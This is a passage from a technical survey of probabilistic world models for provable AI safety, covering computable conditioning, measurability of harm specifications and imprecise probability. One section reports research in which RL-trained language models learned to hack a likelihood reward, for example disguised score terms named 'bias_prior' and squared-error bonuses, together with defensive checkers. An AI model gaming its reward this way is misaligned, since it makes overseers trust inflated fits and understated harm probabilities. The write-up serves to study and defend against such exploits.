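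The construction encodes the halting problem in the digits of a number. The first variable, N, picks a computer program at random from a list of all programs. The second, X, is a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are fair coin tosses, except that if program N halts at step k, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. Sampling X is easy, because a computer only has to run program N for k steps before it chooses digit k. If program n never halts, X has density 1 everywhere given N = n. If it halts, the density alternates between 4/3 and 2/3 in strips, which are narrower the later the program halts. An algorithm that could compute the probability of each n from X could therefore decide which programs halt, so no such algorithm exists. This remains true when the example is smoothed until everything in it is infinitely differentiable. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics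 of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) writes the example as a short program, so an ordinary modelling language can express it.

The result rules out an inference algorithm that works for every model, however slow. Ackerman and colleagues also show when conditioning is computable:

- The observed variable is discrete.
- There is a conditional density that is bounded and that a computer can calculate.
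- The reading is the true quantity plus independent noise, and the noise has a bounded, computable density.

The third case covers most real sensors. If the robot's camera measures its position with normal noise of standard deviation 0.01 metres, the program scores each run by the density of that noise, which never exceeds 40. This makes the conditional distribution computable and keeps the total weight finite. If the noise level is unknown and may be close to zero, the density is unbounded, and the modeller can instead score each run by the probability of the rounded reading, which is at most 1.

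Computable conditionals can still be slow to sample. As Ackerman and colleagues note, cryptography provides finite distributions whose conditionals are thought to be impossible to sample efficiently, and practical tools mostly use approximate inference.

### Likelihood hacking

A natural way to train a language model to write world models is to reward it for programs that make the observed data y probable. The probability a program assigns to y is its normalising constant, Z(y). *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar et al., 2026) shows how this reward goes wrong.

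A genuine statistical model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the data sets that might have occurred. It can make some data more probable only by making other data less so. Karwowski and colleagues therefore define likelihood hacking by an integral. A program hacks the likelihood if, for at least one setting of its input parameters,

∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1,

where the integral runs over all possible data, and becomes a sum if the data are discrete. This is a different requirement from a finite, positive total weight. A program can have a perfectly good Z(y) for every y and still fail it.

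Their examples start from an honest regression. The program draws a slope β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and observes y under a normal distribution with mean βx and standard deviation 1. Here the integral is 1. Two small changes break it:

- Double-counting. The program observes the same y twice, which squares the density. For every β, the integral of the squared density is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28, so the total over all data is 0.28. With a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 1 it would be about 3.5. Observing the data twice therefore pays for a program that predicts with small errors.
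- Density addition. The program observes y under the sum of two identical normal densities. This is not a mixture, which would give each a share of the weight. The integral is 2, and the logarithm of Z(y) rises by 0.69 for every y without any improvement in fit.

Density addition doubles the weight of every run. The doubling cancels when the prover divides by Z, so P(harm) stays the same and only comparisons between programs are affected. Double-counting a reading changes P(harm) itself. Suppose x = 1, the reading is y = 0, and harm means that β exceeds 2. A program that counts the reading once gives a probability of about 0.0023, while one that counts it twice gives 0.00027, because it behaves as if it had twice the evidence.

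#### How soon models found the exploits

Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming. Each program had to model three tosses of a coin of unknown bias. At each training step the model wrote 800 programs, and the reward was an estimate of log Z(y). The instructions allowed the model to use PyMC's `Potential`, which adds an arbitrary term to a program's score.

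The task makes hacking easy to detect. Three tosses have eight possible results, so the researchers could add up Z over all of them and flag any program whose total was clearly different from 1. The logarithm of a probability is also never above 0, so any clearly positive reward must come from an exploit. They checked a sample of five to ten programs every five steps.

In both training runs, which lasted 29 and 28 steps, a program failed the check by step 5. The highest failure rate in any one check was 12.5% in the first run and 20% in the second, though in samples this small that is one or two programs. Programs that used `Potential` made up 4.6% and 3.6% of the valid programs, whereas a heuristic classifier flagged exploits of any kind in 0.8% of the output of seven untrained models. Programs with positive rewards were much rarer, at 64 out of 17,522 in one run and 42 out of 17,042 in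 the other, and some of these rewards reached the cap of +20.

Several exploits had names that made them look like ordinary statistics. One program added −10 log(p + 0.000001) to its score under the label "bias_prior", where p was the coin's probability of heads. This term adds about 7 to the score at p = 0.5 and about 69 at p = 0.001. If p were the probability that a machine injures someone, such a program would imply that injuries almost never happen.

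In a second experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote regressions in Stan, another widely used probabilistic language. One program added the squares of its prediction errors to its score, so worse predictions raised the score. Its reward was 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86. The program's true total weight is infinite, like that of the three-line program at the start of this section. The evaluator returned a finite number only because it integrated β over a bounded range.

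These runs show that exploits appear early, but they are weaker evidence that training makes them dominant. In the regression experiment, the share of hacking programs had no clear upward trend, and the researchers could not get the model to adopt the high-scoring exploits consistently. They report that its output lost variety until only about 5% of its programs were distinct.

#### A language without the exploits

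The proposed defence is to restrict programs to a safe fragment of the language. A program in this fragment must observe each data point exactly once, and may use the value as an ordinary number only after that. It may not add free-standing scores. It may observe data only under proper probability distributions, which rules out density addition. Both branches of a conditional must observe the same data.

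The theorem is that ∫ Z(y) dy = 1 for every program in this fragment and every setting of its parameters. The proof is by induction on the program's structure. A single observation contributes a probability density, which integrates to 1. For one piece of code followed by another, we swap the order of integration and integrate first over the data that the second piece uses, then over the data of the first. Each integral gives 1. Because the total integral is 1, maximising the expected reward, log Z(y), is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the program's distribution of the data and the true one.

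The theorem allows Z(y) to be infinite for some values of y, as long as the set of those values has measure zero. This is harmless for training but matters for safety proofs. The robot's sensor reading of exactly 0 is one such value. The theorem also doesn't cover open-ended loops like the robot's queue, because the fragment has no recursion.

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers on these ideas. SafePyMC inspects compiled PyMC models and rejects any that contain a `Potential` or an unconstrained custom density, or that don't tie their observations to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 hand-picked exploits and accepted an honest program. Across all the training runs, it checked 37,339 valid programs and rejected all 116 that had earned positive rewards. It cannot be complete, because Python code can alter a model while it runs.

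SafeStan works inside the Stan compiler, where the stricter syntax allows stronger guarantees. A lightweight version used during 12 training steps penalised 8 of 4,800 programs, 5 of them only because a comment mentioned `Potential`. Across the selected runs, 11 of 961 sampled programs failed the exact check without a gate, and none of 638 failed when either SafeStan or a language-model judge screened them. If the failure rate had stayed the same and programs were independent, the probability of no failures among 638 would have been below one in a thousand.

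### When scoring is legitimate

A ban on free scores would inconvenience many modellers who use them legitimately. Statisticians use them to encode expert knowledge, to handle measurements capped at a sensor's maximum, and to write mixtures, for which Stan has no built-in construct. Observing a variable twice can also be correct, for instance in nested inference, where one inference runs inside another.

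A flat prior shows why the definition of hacking can be too strict. If β has the same weight everywhere on the real line and y is normally distributed with mean β and standard deviation 1, then Z(y) = 1 for every y, and the posterior of β is a normal distribution centered at y. But the integral of Z over all y is infinite, so the program counts as hacking. If a proof concerns one fixed data set and the people who wrote the program had no reason to inflate Z(y), it is enough for Z(y) to be finite and positive.

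To see how limiting the restrictions are, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from the web and had a language model try to translate them. Of these, 721 (62%) passed unchanged or after mechanical changes, and the researchers confirmed these by comparing the results of both versions. They project that proper priors and a built-in mixture construct would raise the total to 925 (79.5%). The remaining models include some with more specialised likelihoods, such as those for hidden Markov models.

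That drawback seems acceptable when a machine writes the program and the machine's reward depends on the score. For human authors, a reasonable compromise is to allow free scores but require a written justification and a bound for each.

### Checklist

1. Show that every loop ends with probability 1, or add the probability that it doesn't to the bound on harm.
2. Find a finite upper bound on the total weight for the actual data, including rounded and repeated readings.
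3. Find a lower bound above zero on the total weight, and divide the weight of the harmful runs by it.
4. For each continuous reading, state the measured quantity and model the sensor's noise or rounding.
5. List every free score and every data point that the program uses more than once, and check what each does to P(harm), including in other parts of the model.
6. If anyone chose or trained the program's author by likelihood, check that Z(y) integrates to 1 over all possible data.

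## Making harm an event that has a probability

A program that passes these checks gives every event a probability. The proof also needs harm to be one of those events, which depends on the specification, since it picks out a set of trajectories. For the warehouse robot, one line was enough to show that this set is an event. Other specifications sound just as reasonable in English but pick out a set that has no probability, or one whose probability depends on a detail the model leaves open.

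A proof can still give an upper bound on harm when the harm set is not an event, because every set has an outer probability, which is the smallest probability of any event that contains it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses outer probability as a temporary way to state bounds until measurability is proved. If harm has outer probability at most ε, it lies inside an event with probability at most ε, which is all that a regulator needs. But outer probability is not additive, and a set and its complement can both have outer probability 1. A proof that the safe runs have outer probability 1 therefore does not show that harm has outer probability 0.

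### Specifications over steps

In discrete time, the events are the sets of trajectories that can be built from events about finitely many steps by taking complements and countable unions. Jagtap and colleagues get a single probability measure on these events by assuming only that the states and disturbances come from Borel spaces and that the function from state and disturbance to next state is measurable. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gives the same result for any model with a probability kernel at each step.

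"Harm at some step" is then also an event. The robot's harm set was a union of 100 events, one for each step. Without a time limit, the union covers infinitely many steps but is still countable, so it remains an event.

Richer specifications use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. An example for the robot is: "At every step from 0 to 90, if the robot is more than 0.5 metres off centre, it comes within 0.2 metres of the centre in the next 10 steps." Every formula of this kind is an event, by induction on how someone builds the formula:

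- A condition on the present state, such as |x| > 0.5, is an event if the states that satisfy it form a Borel set.
- "Not", "and" and "or" correspond to complement, intersection and union.
- "Eventually" is a union over the steps in its time window, and "always" is an intersection.
- "φ until ψ" is a union over steps s. For each s, it requires ψ to hold at s and φ to hold at every step before s.

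Each case combines countably many events, and a formula has finitely many parts, so the induction covers all of them.

Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, proves a numerical version for formulas without "until". It replaces true and false with robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula, which is negative when the trajectory violates it. For "always |x| < 1", the robustness is 1 minus the largest distance from the centre, so a run that peaks at 0.6 metres has robustness 0.4 and one that reaches 1.02 has −0.02. Renganathan shows that the robustness at step t is a random variable that depends only on the states up to t + H, where H is the formula's horizon. The nested formula above has a horizon of 100 steps, 90 for the outer window and 10 for the inner one.

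A robustness of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. This doesn't matter for the robot, because its position equals 1 metre with probability zero. If a wall stopped the robot at 1 metre, many runs could have a robustness of exactly zero, and the specification would need a rule for whether touching the wall counts as harm.

### Probabilities inside a specification

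Some specifications contain a probability, such as "At every step, the probability of leaving the lane at the next step is at most 1 in 1,000." The claim about the next step is true in some states and false in others, and the prover needs the set of states where it is true to be an event. For the robot, this set is the interval of positions within about 0.94 metres of the centre, which is an event. In general, ensuring that the set is an event requires the probability of each trajectory event to be a measurable function of the starting state.

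The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, in the form that Marion proved in Lean, gives a kernel from the starting state to whole trajectories. A kernel is by definition measurable in the starting state. Marion points out that an earlier formal proof by Johannes Hölzl and a standard textbook by Olav Kallenberg build only a measure on trajectories. The Lean version also gives kernels that start from a whole history, which a model with memory needs. Because these kernels are measurable, an inner probability claim can serve as an ordinary condition on the state or history, so by induction probability operators can be nested to any depth.

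### Instants in continuous time

In continuous time, the event that harm occurs at some time is a union over uncountably many times, and a σ-algebra is only guaranteed to be closed under countable unions. Two simple processes show the problem. Let time run from 0 to 1. The process X is 0 at all times. The process Y is 1 at a single instant U, which the program draws uniformly, and 0 at all other times.

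At any fixed time t, Y(t) is 1 with probability zero, because U almost surely differs from t. The probability that Y is 1 at some time in a countable list is also zero. So X and Y give the same probability to every event that countable operations can build from statements about single times. Yet the event "the process is 1 at some time" has probability 0 for X and 1 for Y, so it cannot be one of those events. If Y represented a fault in a machine, a simulator that checked the machine at fixed times would miss the fault with probability 1, however often it checked.

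The definition of an event can be widened to include this set. *On the Metric Temporal Logic for Continuous Stochastic Processes* (Ikeda, Yamagata and Kihara, 2023) proves that every formula of metric temporal logic, which attaches time windows to its operators, is an event under mild assumptions. The process must be jointly measurable, meaning that its state is a measurable function of time and chance together. The probability space must also be complete, meaning that every subset of an event with probability zero is itself an event.

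The hard case in Ikeda and colleagues' proof is "until". For each run and each time t, they define the next moment after t at which a formula holds. This moment comes before u exactly when the formula holds at some time between t and u, and a theorem from capacity theory shows that this is an event. The next moment is also right-continuous in t and therefore jointly measurable, which lets the induction continue. Ikeda and colleagues note that earlier papers had used such probabilities without proving that the probabilities exist.

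Both X and Y are jointly measurable, so the theorem shows that "ever 1" is an event for each, but its probability is still 0 for one and 1 for the other. A modeller who describes a process only by its distribution at fixed times has therefore not specified the probability of harm.

Path regularity fills this gap. A path is right-continuous if the state just after any moment is close to the state at that moment. If two processes have right-continuous paths and agree almost surely at each fixed time, they also agree almost surely at every time at once. They agree at all rational times because there are only countably many, and right-continuity extends this to the rest. Y is not right-continuous, because it is 1 at U and 0 immediately afterwards. If the fault instead starts at U and lasts for a thousandth of the time span, the path is right-continuous, and checking the rational times is enough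 to detect the fault. The process then also differs from X at fixed times, since the fault is present at most of them with probability 0.001.

Renganathan uses the same idea for robustness in continuous time, assuming that paths are right-continuous with left limits and that the conditions in the formula are continuous functions of the state. The largest or smallest value over a time window then equals the largest or smallest value over the window's rational times and its right-hand end. As the window moves, this value also follows a right-continuous path with left limits, so the argument covers nested operators too. Most physical models meet these assumptions, including diffusions and models with occasional jumps.

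#### A grid that never finds the answer

Even when harm is an event, its probability on a time grid can differ from its probability in continuous time, however fine the grid. Ikeda and colleagues give an example with Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time d is normally distributed with variance d. Except in cases with total probability zero, their formula holds exactly when the path first reaches 1 between times 8 and 9, which has probability about 0.015. On any grid with two or more points per unit of time, the formula's probability is exactly 0.

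One part of the formula is true at only one instant before τ − 3, namely τ − 5. This part requires a condition to hold throughout an open window of length 1. The condition lasts for a stretch of length 1, so the window fits in only one position. On a grid with n points per unit of time, the stretch contains n points and the open window contains n − 1, so the window fits in two neighbouring positions. The formula also requires an isolated instant at which this part is true, and there is none on a grid.

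This needs three layers of nested operators, which few engineers would write by hand. Ikeda and colleagues also prove that, for formulas without "until" or nested operators, grid probabilities converge to the continuous one for a broad class of one-dimensional diffusions with bounded drift. "The robot never leaves the lane before time T" is such a formula, and a continuous-time version of the robot with capped motors could satisfy their conditions. So a fine enough grid closely approximates the probabilities of the simplest safety claims, but more elaborate claims need a separate argument.

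### When harm depends on what could have happened

An appendix to the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues defines an action as causing harm if its outcome is worse than a default level that the modeller sets and there is an alternative action that would have led to a better outcome. The equations of the causal model determine the outcome of each action, so the quantifier that can cause trouble is "there is an alternative action".

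In the robot example, this quantifier can be eliminated. Suppose an outcome has utility 1 if the robot stays in the lane and 0 if it leaves, the default utility is 1, and the motors can correct by at most 0.15 metres in a step. From position x, with disturbance w, some correction keeps the robot in the lane exactly when |x + w| < 1.15. So the robot's choice causes harm if it leaves the lane when |x + w| < 1.15, and this condition defines an event. The definition counts only avoidable exits, so a robot at 0.9 metres that steers inwards as hard as it can does no harm if a disturbance still pushes it over the nearer edge.

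Most models have no such formula, and the harm set is then a union over all alternatives. If there are finitely or countably many alternatives, the union is an event. If an alternative is a real number, such as a steering angle, we can plot the random part of the run on one axis and the alternative on the other. The harm set is then the projection onto the first axis of the region where the alternative would have been better. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (Sabok, Staton and colleagues, 2020) relies on the standard fact that the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel.

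#### Analytic sets

The projection still has a probability. A set is analytic if it is the image of a Borel set under a Borel function from another Polish space, which is a space with a complete notion of distance and a countable dense subset, such as the real line or the space of continuous paths over a fixed period. Every projection in the picture above is therefore analytic. According to the appendix to *Consistent Price Systems under Model Uncertainty* (2014), countable unions and intersections of analytic sets are analytic, and so are the images and preimages of analytic sets under Borel functions. The complement of an analytic set is generally not analytic.

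Every analytic set is universally measurable, as *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) records, and so is its complement. For any probability distribution P, there are therefore two Borel sets, one inside the harm set and one containing it, with the same probability under P. That shared probability is the probability of harm, though the two Borel sets may depend on P. The semantics then has to use universally measurable functions instead of Borel ones. *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) applies the same theorem to the set of states from which the highest probability of meeting the specification, over all policies, is 1.

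Specifications with alternating quantifiers can define sets more complex than analytic sets. For example, "The robot had an alternative after which nothing the pedestrian could have done would have led to a collision" contains a "there is" followed by a "for all", both over continuous choices. *Probabilistic modal μ-calculus with independent product* (2012) explains that the usual axioms of set theory cannot show that all such sets are universally measurable. A proof about a particular specification can still succeed, because the regions it defines are usually simple. But if a specification language allows such quantifiers without restriction, the axioms do not guarantee that every specification has a probability.

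#### When the projection is a Borel set

Continuity removes the problem in most practical cases. If the utility of the outcome changes continuously with the alternative, a better real-valued alternative exists exactly when a better rational one does. The rational alternatives are countable, so the harm set is a countable union of Borel sets.

A theorem of Arsenin and Kunugui also covers many discontinuous cases. For each random outcome, the better alternatives form a slice of the marked region. If the region is Borel and every slice is σ-compact, the projection is Borel. A set is σ-compact if it is a countable union of compact sets, which in ordinary space are the closed and bounded ones. The real line is σ-compact because it is the union of the intervals from −n to n. Every open or closed subset of the line is also σ-compact, but the set of irrational numbers is not.

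Utilities that jump at a few thresholds, such as the one between "collision" and "no collision", usually satisfy this condition because their slices are unions of intervals. More care is needed when an alternative is an infinite sequence of corrections, because the space of all infinite sequences of real numbers is not σ-compact. The space becomes compact if each correction has fixed upper and lower limits, as corrections made by real motors do.

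Ammann's 2026 thesis aims for modelling languages whose state spaces need only be σ-compact. It gives no reason for this limit, and σ-compactness has many other uses, so the thesis should not be read as a response to the projection problem. The limit also wouldn't solve that problem, because the theorem requires the slices to be σ-compact, not just the whole space. The plane is σ-compact, for example, yet it contains Borel sets whose projections are not Borel. The thesis's example specification avoids the problem because the only alternative it considers is that the system does nothing.

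### Random functions

A world model may draw a whole function at random, such as the load on a warehouse floor at every position. The natural specification is that harm occurs if the load exceeds the limit at some position. Harm defined this way may not be an event, and it is not one in the usual semantics for programs that draw random functions.

Sabok and colleagues recall Robert Aumann's 1961 theorem that no σ-algebra on the set of measurable functions from the real numbers to {true, false} makes evaluation measurable. Evaluation is the operation that takes f and x and returns f(x). A language whose programs can return functions therefore needs a foundation other than ordinary measure theory.

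Quasi-Borel spaces are a common choice. A quasi-Borel space is a set together with a collection of admissible ways to draw a random member of it, each of which is a function from the real numbers into the set. In Staton's slides, the definition has three conditions:

- Every constant function is admissible.
- An admissible function is still admissible after a measurable transformation of its input.
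- If someone splits the real line into countably many measurable pieces and uses an admissible function on each, the combined function is admissible.

A subset of the space is an event if, for every admissible way of drawing a member of the space, the inputs that produce a member of the subset form a Borel set. This reverses the usual order, in which the events are fixed first and determine which random draws are admissible.

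Sabok and colleagues show that "non-empty" is not an event for random sets of real numbers. Some Borel regions in the plane have a projection onto the horizontal axis that is not Borel. Given such a region, drawing a point r on that axis and returning the vertical slice above r is an admissible way to draw a random set of real numbers. The slice is non-empty exactly when r is in the projection, so the values of r that give a non-empty set do not form a Borel set. If the load on the floor exceeds the limit exactly at the points in the slice, then "exceeds the limit somewhere" is not an event either.

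They also prove that, in this semantics, if a number a is drawn from a normal distribution, the random set {a} has the same distribution as the empty set. A program that tests whether its input equals a secret random number is thus equivalent to one that always answers "false", which matches the intuition that nobody can guess the number. In a safety model, a hazard at one random point is therefore the same as no hazard. With times in place of positions, these two cases are the processes Y and X from the discussion of continuous time.

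The proof needs only two properties of the semantics. Every map that a program can define from the real numbers to {true, false} must be Borel, and every Borel map from the plane to {true, false} must be available. Any other semantics with function types and these two properties will also be unable to tell the random point from the empty set. It seems better to change the specification than to look for a cleverer semantics, and several replacements are events:

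- The load exceeds the limit at a particular position, or at one of a countable list of positions.
- The load exceeds the limit over a total length of more than 1 centimetre. Sabok and colleagues note that the length of a random set is a legitimate measurement.
- The load exceeds the limit at some rational position. For a continuous load, this is equivalent to exceeding it somewhere.

The last replacement matches a standard practice in statistics. *The Statistical Compass* notes that the largest value over a big family of functions may not be measurable, so statisticians add assumptions such as separability to make it an ordinary random variable. Here separability means that a countable subfamily determines the largest value.

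### Neural networks as predicates

The condition for harm may itself be a neural network, for example one that scores camera images for how dangerous the situation looks. If training is over and the weights are fixed, this causes no measurability problem, even if the network is very large or nobody can explain it. Ammann notes that a neural network is a continuous function. The states that score at least a threshold c are therefore the preimage of a closed set, so they form a closed set, which is Borel.

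Many systems use a network's score to choose a class, such as "dangerous" or "safe", and the class jumps as the input changes. The jump is harmless in discrete time, because the states in each class still form a Borel set. In continuous time, the jump can recreate the process Y. If the score rises smoothly to the threshold c, touches it at one instant and falls again, the class is "dangerous" only at that instant. Renganathan's argument needs continuous conditions, so the specification should compare the raw score with c rather than use the class.

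Continuity also helps with specifications about attacks on the network, such as the claim that some image within a given distance of the camera's image would score above c. This claim quantifies over uncountably many images, but those with rational pixel values are enough to decide it, so it is an event. None of this implies that the network recognises harm correctly.

### Whether this is only a technicality

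An engineer may object that non-Borel projections arise with real numbers but never in a simulator, because computers have finitely many states. If the robot's position takes 64 bits, there are at most 2^6400 trajectories of 100 steps. Every subset of a finite set can be an event, and Degenne observes that every function from such a set is then measurable.

The objection is right about the simulator, but nobody can add up the probabilities of 2^6400 trajectories, so a proof uses the real-valued model. The robot's certificate, for example, depended on an integral against a normal density. The theorem is about the real-valued model, so harm must be an event in that model. Showing that the bound also holds for the computer's arithmetic takes a separate argument.

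The finite version can also give a different answer. A Brownian motion that starts at 0 reaches 1 within one unit of time with probability about 0.32, but a grid that checks only at the end of that time gives 0.16. A finer grid closes this gap, but not the one in Ikeda and colleagues' example, where every fine grid gives 0 and continuous time gives 0.015. If an engineer treats the grid as the model, its answer is right by definition, but "at all times" then means "whenever the simulator checks", so harm between two checks doesn't count.

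For a discrete-time model whose specification doesn't quantify over real numbers, measurability is a technicality and should take one short lemma per component. It deserves more attention when time is continuous, when the specification mentions alternatives, or when the model samples functions. Even then, a specification that has no probability is probably less dangerous than an English sentence with two reasonable formal versions whose probabilities are very different.

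### Languages that are measurable by construction

A practical remedy is to design the languages for models and specifications so that nobody can write an unmeasurable one. The basic types are standard Borel spaces, which include the real numbers and every countable set. Staton's slides note that countable products of standard Borel spaces are again standard Borel, so sequences of states belong to the same family. The designer proves once that each primitive operation is measurable and that each way of combining programs preserves this. Every program that type-checks then denotes a kernel, without further work by its author. The same design suits specifications:

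| Part of the specification | Is it an event? | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the present state, including a network's score | Yes | The function is Borel |
| "Not", "and", "or", and temporal operators over steps | Yes | Nothing |
| Probability of a later event | Yes | Each step is a kernel |
| Temporal operators in continuous time | Yes, in a complete space | Paths are right-continuous |
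| "There is an alternative", from a countable list | Yes | Nothing |
| "There is an alternative", over real numbers | Yes, at least in a completed space | For a Borel set, utility is continuous in the alternative or the slices are σ-compact |
| Alternating quantifiers over real numbers | Not in general provable | Each case separately |
| "Somewhere", for a random function | Not in quasi-Borel spaces | Replace it with rational positions or a minimum length |

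A language could leave out the last three rows and offer a safer primitive, such as the best outcome over a closed and bounded range of alternatives. This primitive would accept only utilities that are continuous in the alternative. That excludes some legitimate specifications, but most engineering ones seem to fit.

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already treats kernels this way. Degenne describes a Mathlib kernel as a function from states to measures, paired with a proof that the function is measurable. Composing two kernels builds the new proof from the two old ones. A user must prove measurability to define a kernel by hand, but never has to when assembling a world model from library operations.

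In Mathlib, a measure assigns a number to every set, and for a set that is not an event this number is the outer measure. Lean will therefore accept "P(harm) is at most ε" without a proof that harm is an event, which can mislead a reader of the finished proof. The upper bound is sound, but treating 1 − P(harm) as the exact probability of safety requires the missing proof.

The other convention concerns running two kernels side by side. This construction requires both kernels to be s-finite, meaning that each is a countable sum of kernels with bounded total weight. Mathlib defines the combination for all kernels but sets it to zero if either is not s-finite. A zero kernel gives harm a weight of zero, so it satisfies any safety bound. Kernels that always return a probability distribution are s-finite, so the remedy is to prove that the whole model is such a kernel and to state this in the same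 theorem as the bound.

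## Choices in the model that carry no probability

A kernel gives one probability distribution for each state, but a modeller often cannot justify a single distribution. Nobody knows how likely a warehouse worker is to step into the lane as the robot approaches, and workers may change their habits once they get used to the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling such behaviour with nondeterminism, where the world model allows a set of behaviours for each person, each perhaps random, and the verifier has to check every one. They doubt that anyone could write an accurate, readable model of human behaviour, but a set of possible behaviours is at least readable.

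Unknown physical parameters can be treated the same way. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) gives the example of a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal, where each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. After two moves, the robot has reached the goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. The possible distributions over its final position form a credal set, which is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

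The safety claim then becomes "for every distribution the model allows, P(harm) is at most ε". If harm means not arriving after two moves, ε must be at least 0.64. Using the midpoint 0.75 for both moves would give 0.44. ARIA's call for proposals requires the stricter standard, a bound that holds for all models in a class. It lists credal sets as a baseline way to combine probability with nondeterminism.

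### When the choice happens

Suppose the robot reaches a fork and tosses a fair coin c to pick aisle 0 or aisle 1. A pallet blocks aisle b, and harm occurs if b = c. Nobody has a probability for b. If b is fixed before the toss, the probability of harm is 1/2 whichever aisle it is. If b may depend on c, a person who sees the robot turn can push the pallet into its path, and the worst case is 1. The two cases differ only in the order of averaging and maximising:

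max over b of E[harm] = 1/2, but E[max over b of harm] = 1.

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, so a proof against a chooser who sees everything also covers one who sees less.

Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic*, call the two choosers adaptive and oblivious adversaries. An oblivious adversary fixes its answers before any random draw. In one of their examples, a cache holds one of two pages, and the program loads a random page after every miss. An adaptive adversary can make all n requests miss, while an oblivious one succeeds with probability 1/2^n.

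Even an oblivious adversary's answer can depend on a coin if the program reads the answers in order from a list. Suppose the program tosses a coin x, reads and ignores one answer if x = 0, and then reads an answer z. With the list 1, 0, the program reads z = 1 when x = 1 and z = 0 when x = 0, so z always equals x even though the adversary wrote the list before the toss. Chen and colleagues' proof rules therefore track which coins have leaked in this way.

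The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues' appendix also fixes the order of choices, perhaps unintentionally. The set of allowed distributions depends on the robot's action, so the environment chooses after the robot has acted, and it chooses afresh at every step. If the pallet moves during that step, the robot gains nothing by choosing its action at random. An unknown constant, such as a slight tilt in the floor, becomes a tilt that can change at every step. This treatment is sound but can be pessimistic. The modeller can avoid the pessimism by making the pallet's position or the tilt part of the state, with an unknown starting value that then stays the same.

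### Why the two kinds of choice do not mix freely

Write t + u for "toss a fair coin and do t or u", and t ⊕ u for "someone chooses t or u". Three laws look harmless:

- A choice between two copies of the same thing makes no difference.
- The order in which the two options are listed makes no difference.
- Tossing first or choosing first makes no difference: (t ⊕ u) + (v ⊕ w) = (t + v) ⊕ (u + w).

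Together they are fatal, by a known argument that appears in Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*:

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u.

The unknown choice has become a fair coin, and the worst-case probability of harm has dropped from 1 to 1/2. Only the third law fails at the fork. If t and w are harm and u and v are safety, the worst case is 1 on the left side of the law and 1/2 on the right.

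Semantics usually describes each kind of effect by a monad, which is a type of result together with a rule for running one step after another. For nondeterminism the results are sets, and for probability they are distributions. The standard way to combine two monads is a distributive law. Here, the law would turn a distribution over sets into a set of distributions and satisfy four equations. Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel showed, with a proof they credit to Gordon Plotkin, that no such law exists. In *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws*, Zwart and Marsden (2020) trace this to the first two laws above, which both kinds of choice obey. They also report a stronger result by Fredrik Dahlqvist and Renato Neves, that the combined type has no monad structure at all.

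*noDice* (2026) warns that a naive semantics can give c1; (c2; c3) a different meaning from (c1; c2); c3. Take a program that tosses a coin, forgets the result, and then lets someone choose a or b. If we combine the first two steps first, nothing random is left, and the possible results are "certainly a" and "certainly b". If we combine the last two first, the choice can still depend on the coin. The chooser can then pick a on heads and b on tails, which adds a third possible distribution, half a and half b. Two people who split this program at different points would therefore be proving things about different sets of distributions.

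#### Two repairs

One repair is to let the chooser toss coins as well. The half-and-half mixture is then always allowed, the set of results is convex, and the brackets no longer matter. Allowing mixtures does not raise the upper bound on P(harm), because a mixture's P(harm) is an average of its members'. In terms of monads, the repair weakens the distributive law by dropping one of its four equations. *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (2024) extends both the impossibility result and this kind of repair beyond discrete probabilities.

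With convex sets, the result still depends on the order of tossing and choosing. At the fork, "toss, then choose" gives any probability of harm from 0 to 1, while "choose, then toss" gives exactly 1/2. This is correct if the program's order matches the order of events in the warehouse. But a program may look up a fact well after it was settled, such as checking the pallet's position only after the robot has turned, and the semantics would then treat that fact as a new choice made at the time of the lookup.

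Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) fix this by naming the unknowns. A program with named yes-or-no unknowns denotes a function that maps each combination of answers to a distribution over results. Branches share an answer if they use the same name and get independent answers otherwise. If both branches after the toss use the name "pallet", harm has probability 1/2. If they use "pallet-if-0" and "pallet-if-1", it can have any probability from 0 to 1. The modeller's choice of names thus states whether the unknown can react to the coin, and the order of the lines no longer matters. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining named programs never gives a larger set than combining convex sets, and sometimes gives a smaller one.

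Their 2026 language builds this into Haskell's type checker, which rejects a program that uses one name twice on the same path. Computing exact bounds takes 2^k passes for k unknowns, and the problem is #P-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely. Interval arithmetic needs only one pass and is sound but loose. In one example, it gives bounds of −5 and 5 for an expected score whose true value is 0. The language also offers a gradient search for the worst case, but a search that stops early reports too mild a worst case, so this method can find problems but cannot prove that there are none.

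The paper's road-crossing robot makes two moves, scores 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for ending in the middle, and moves forwards with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The paper reports a worst expected score of 4.5. But if both moves go forwards with probability 0.5 and the robot otherwise stays put, which the model allows, it ends in the middle half the time and on the far side a quarter of the time, so its expected score is −2.5. The error may come from the search or from a slip in the printed example, but a checked enumeration would have caught it in either case.

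The theory so far covers only finitely many outcomes and programs without unbounded loops. The warehouse robot's position is real-valued, so its proof needs the older convex-set interpretation.

### What a sound abstraction is

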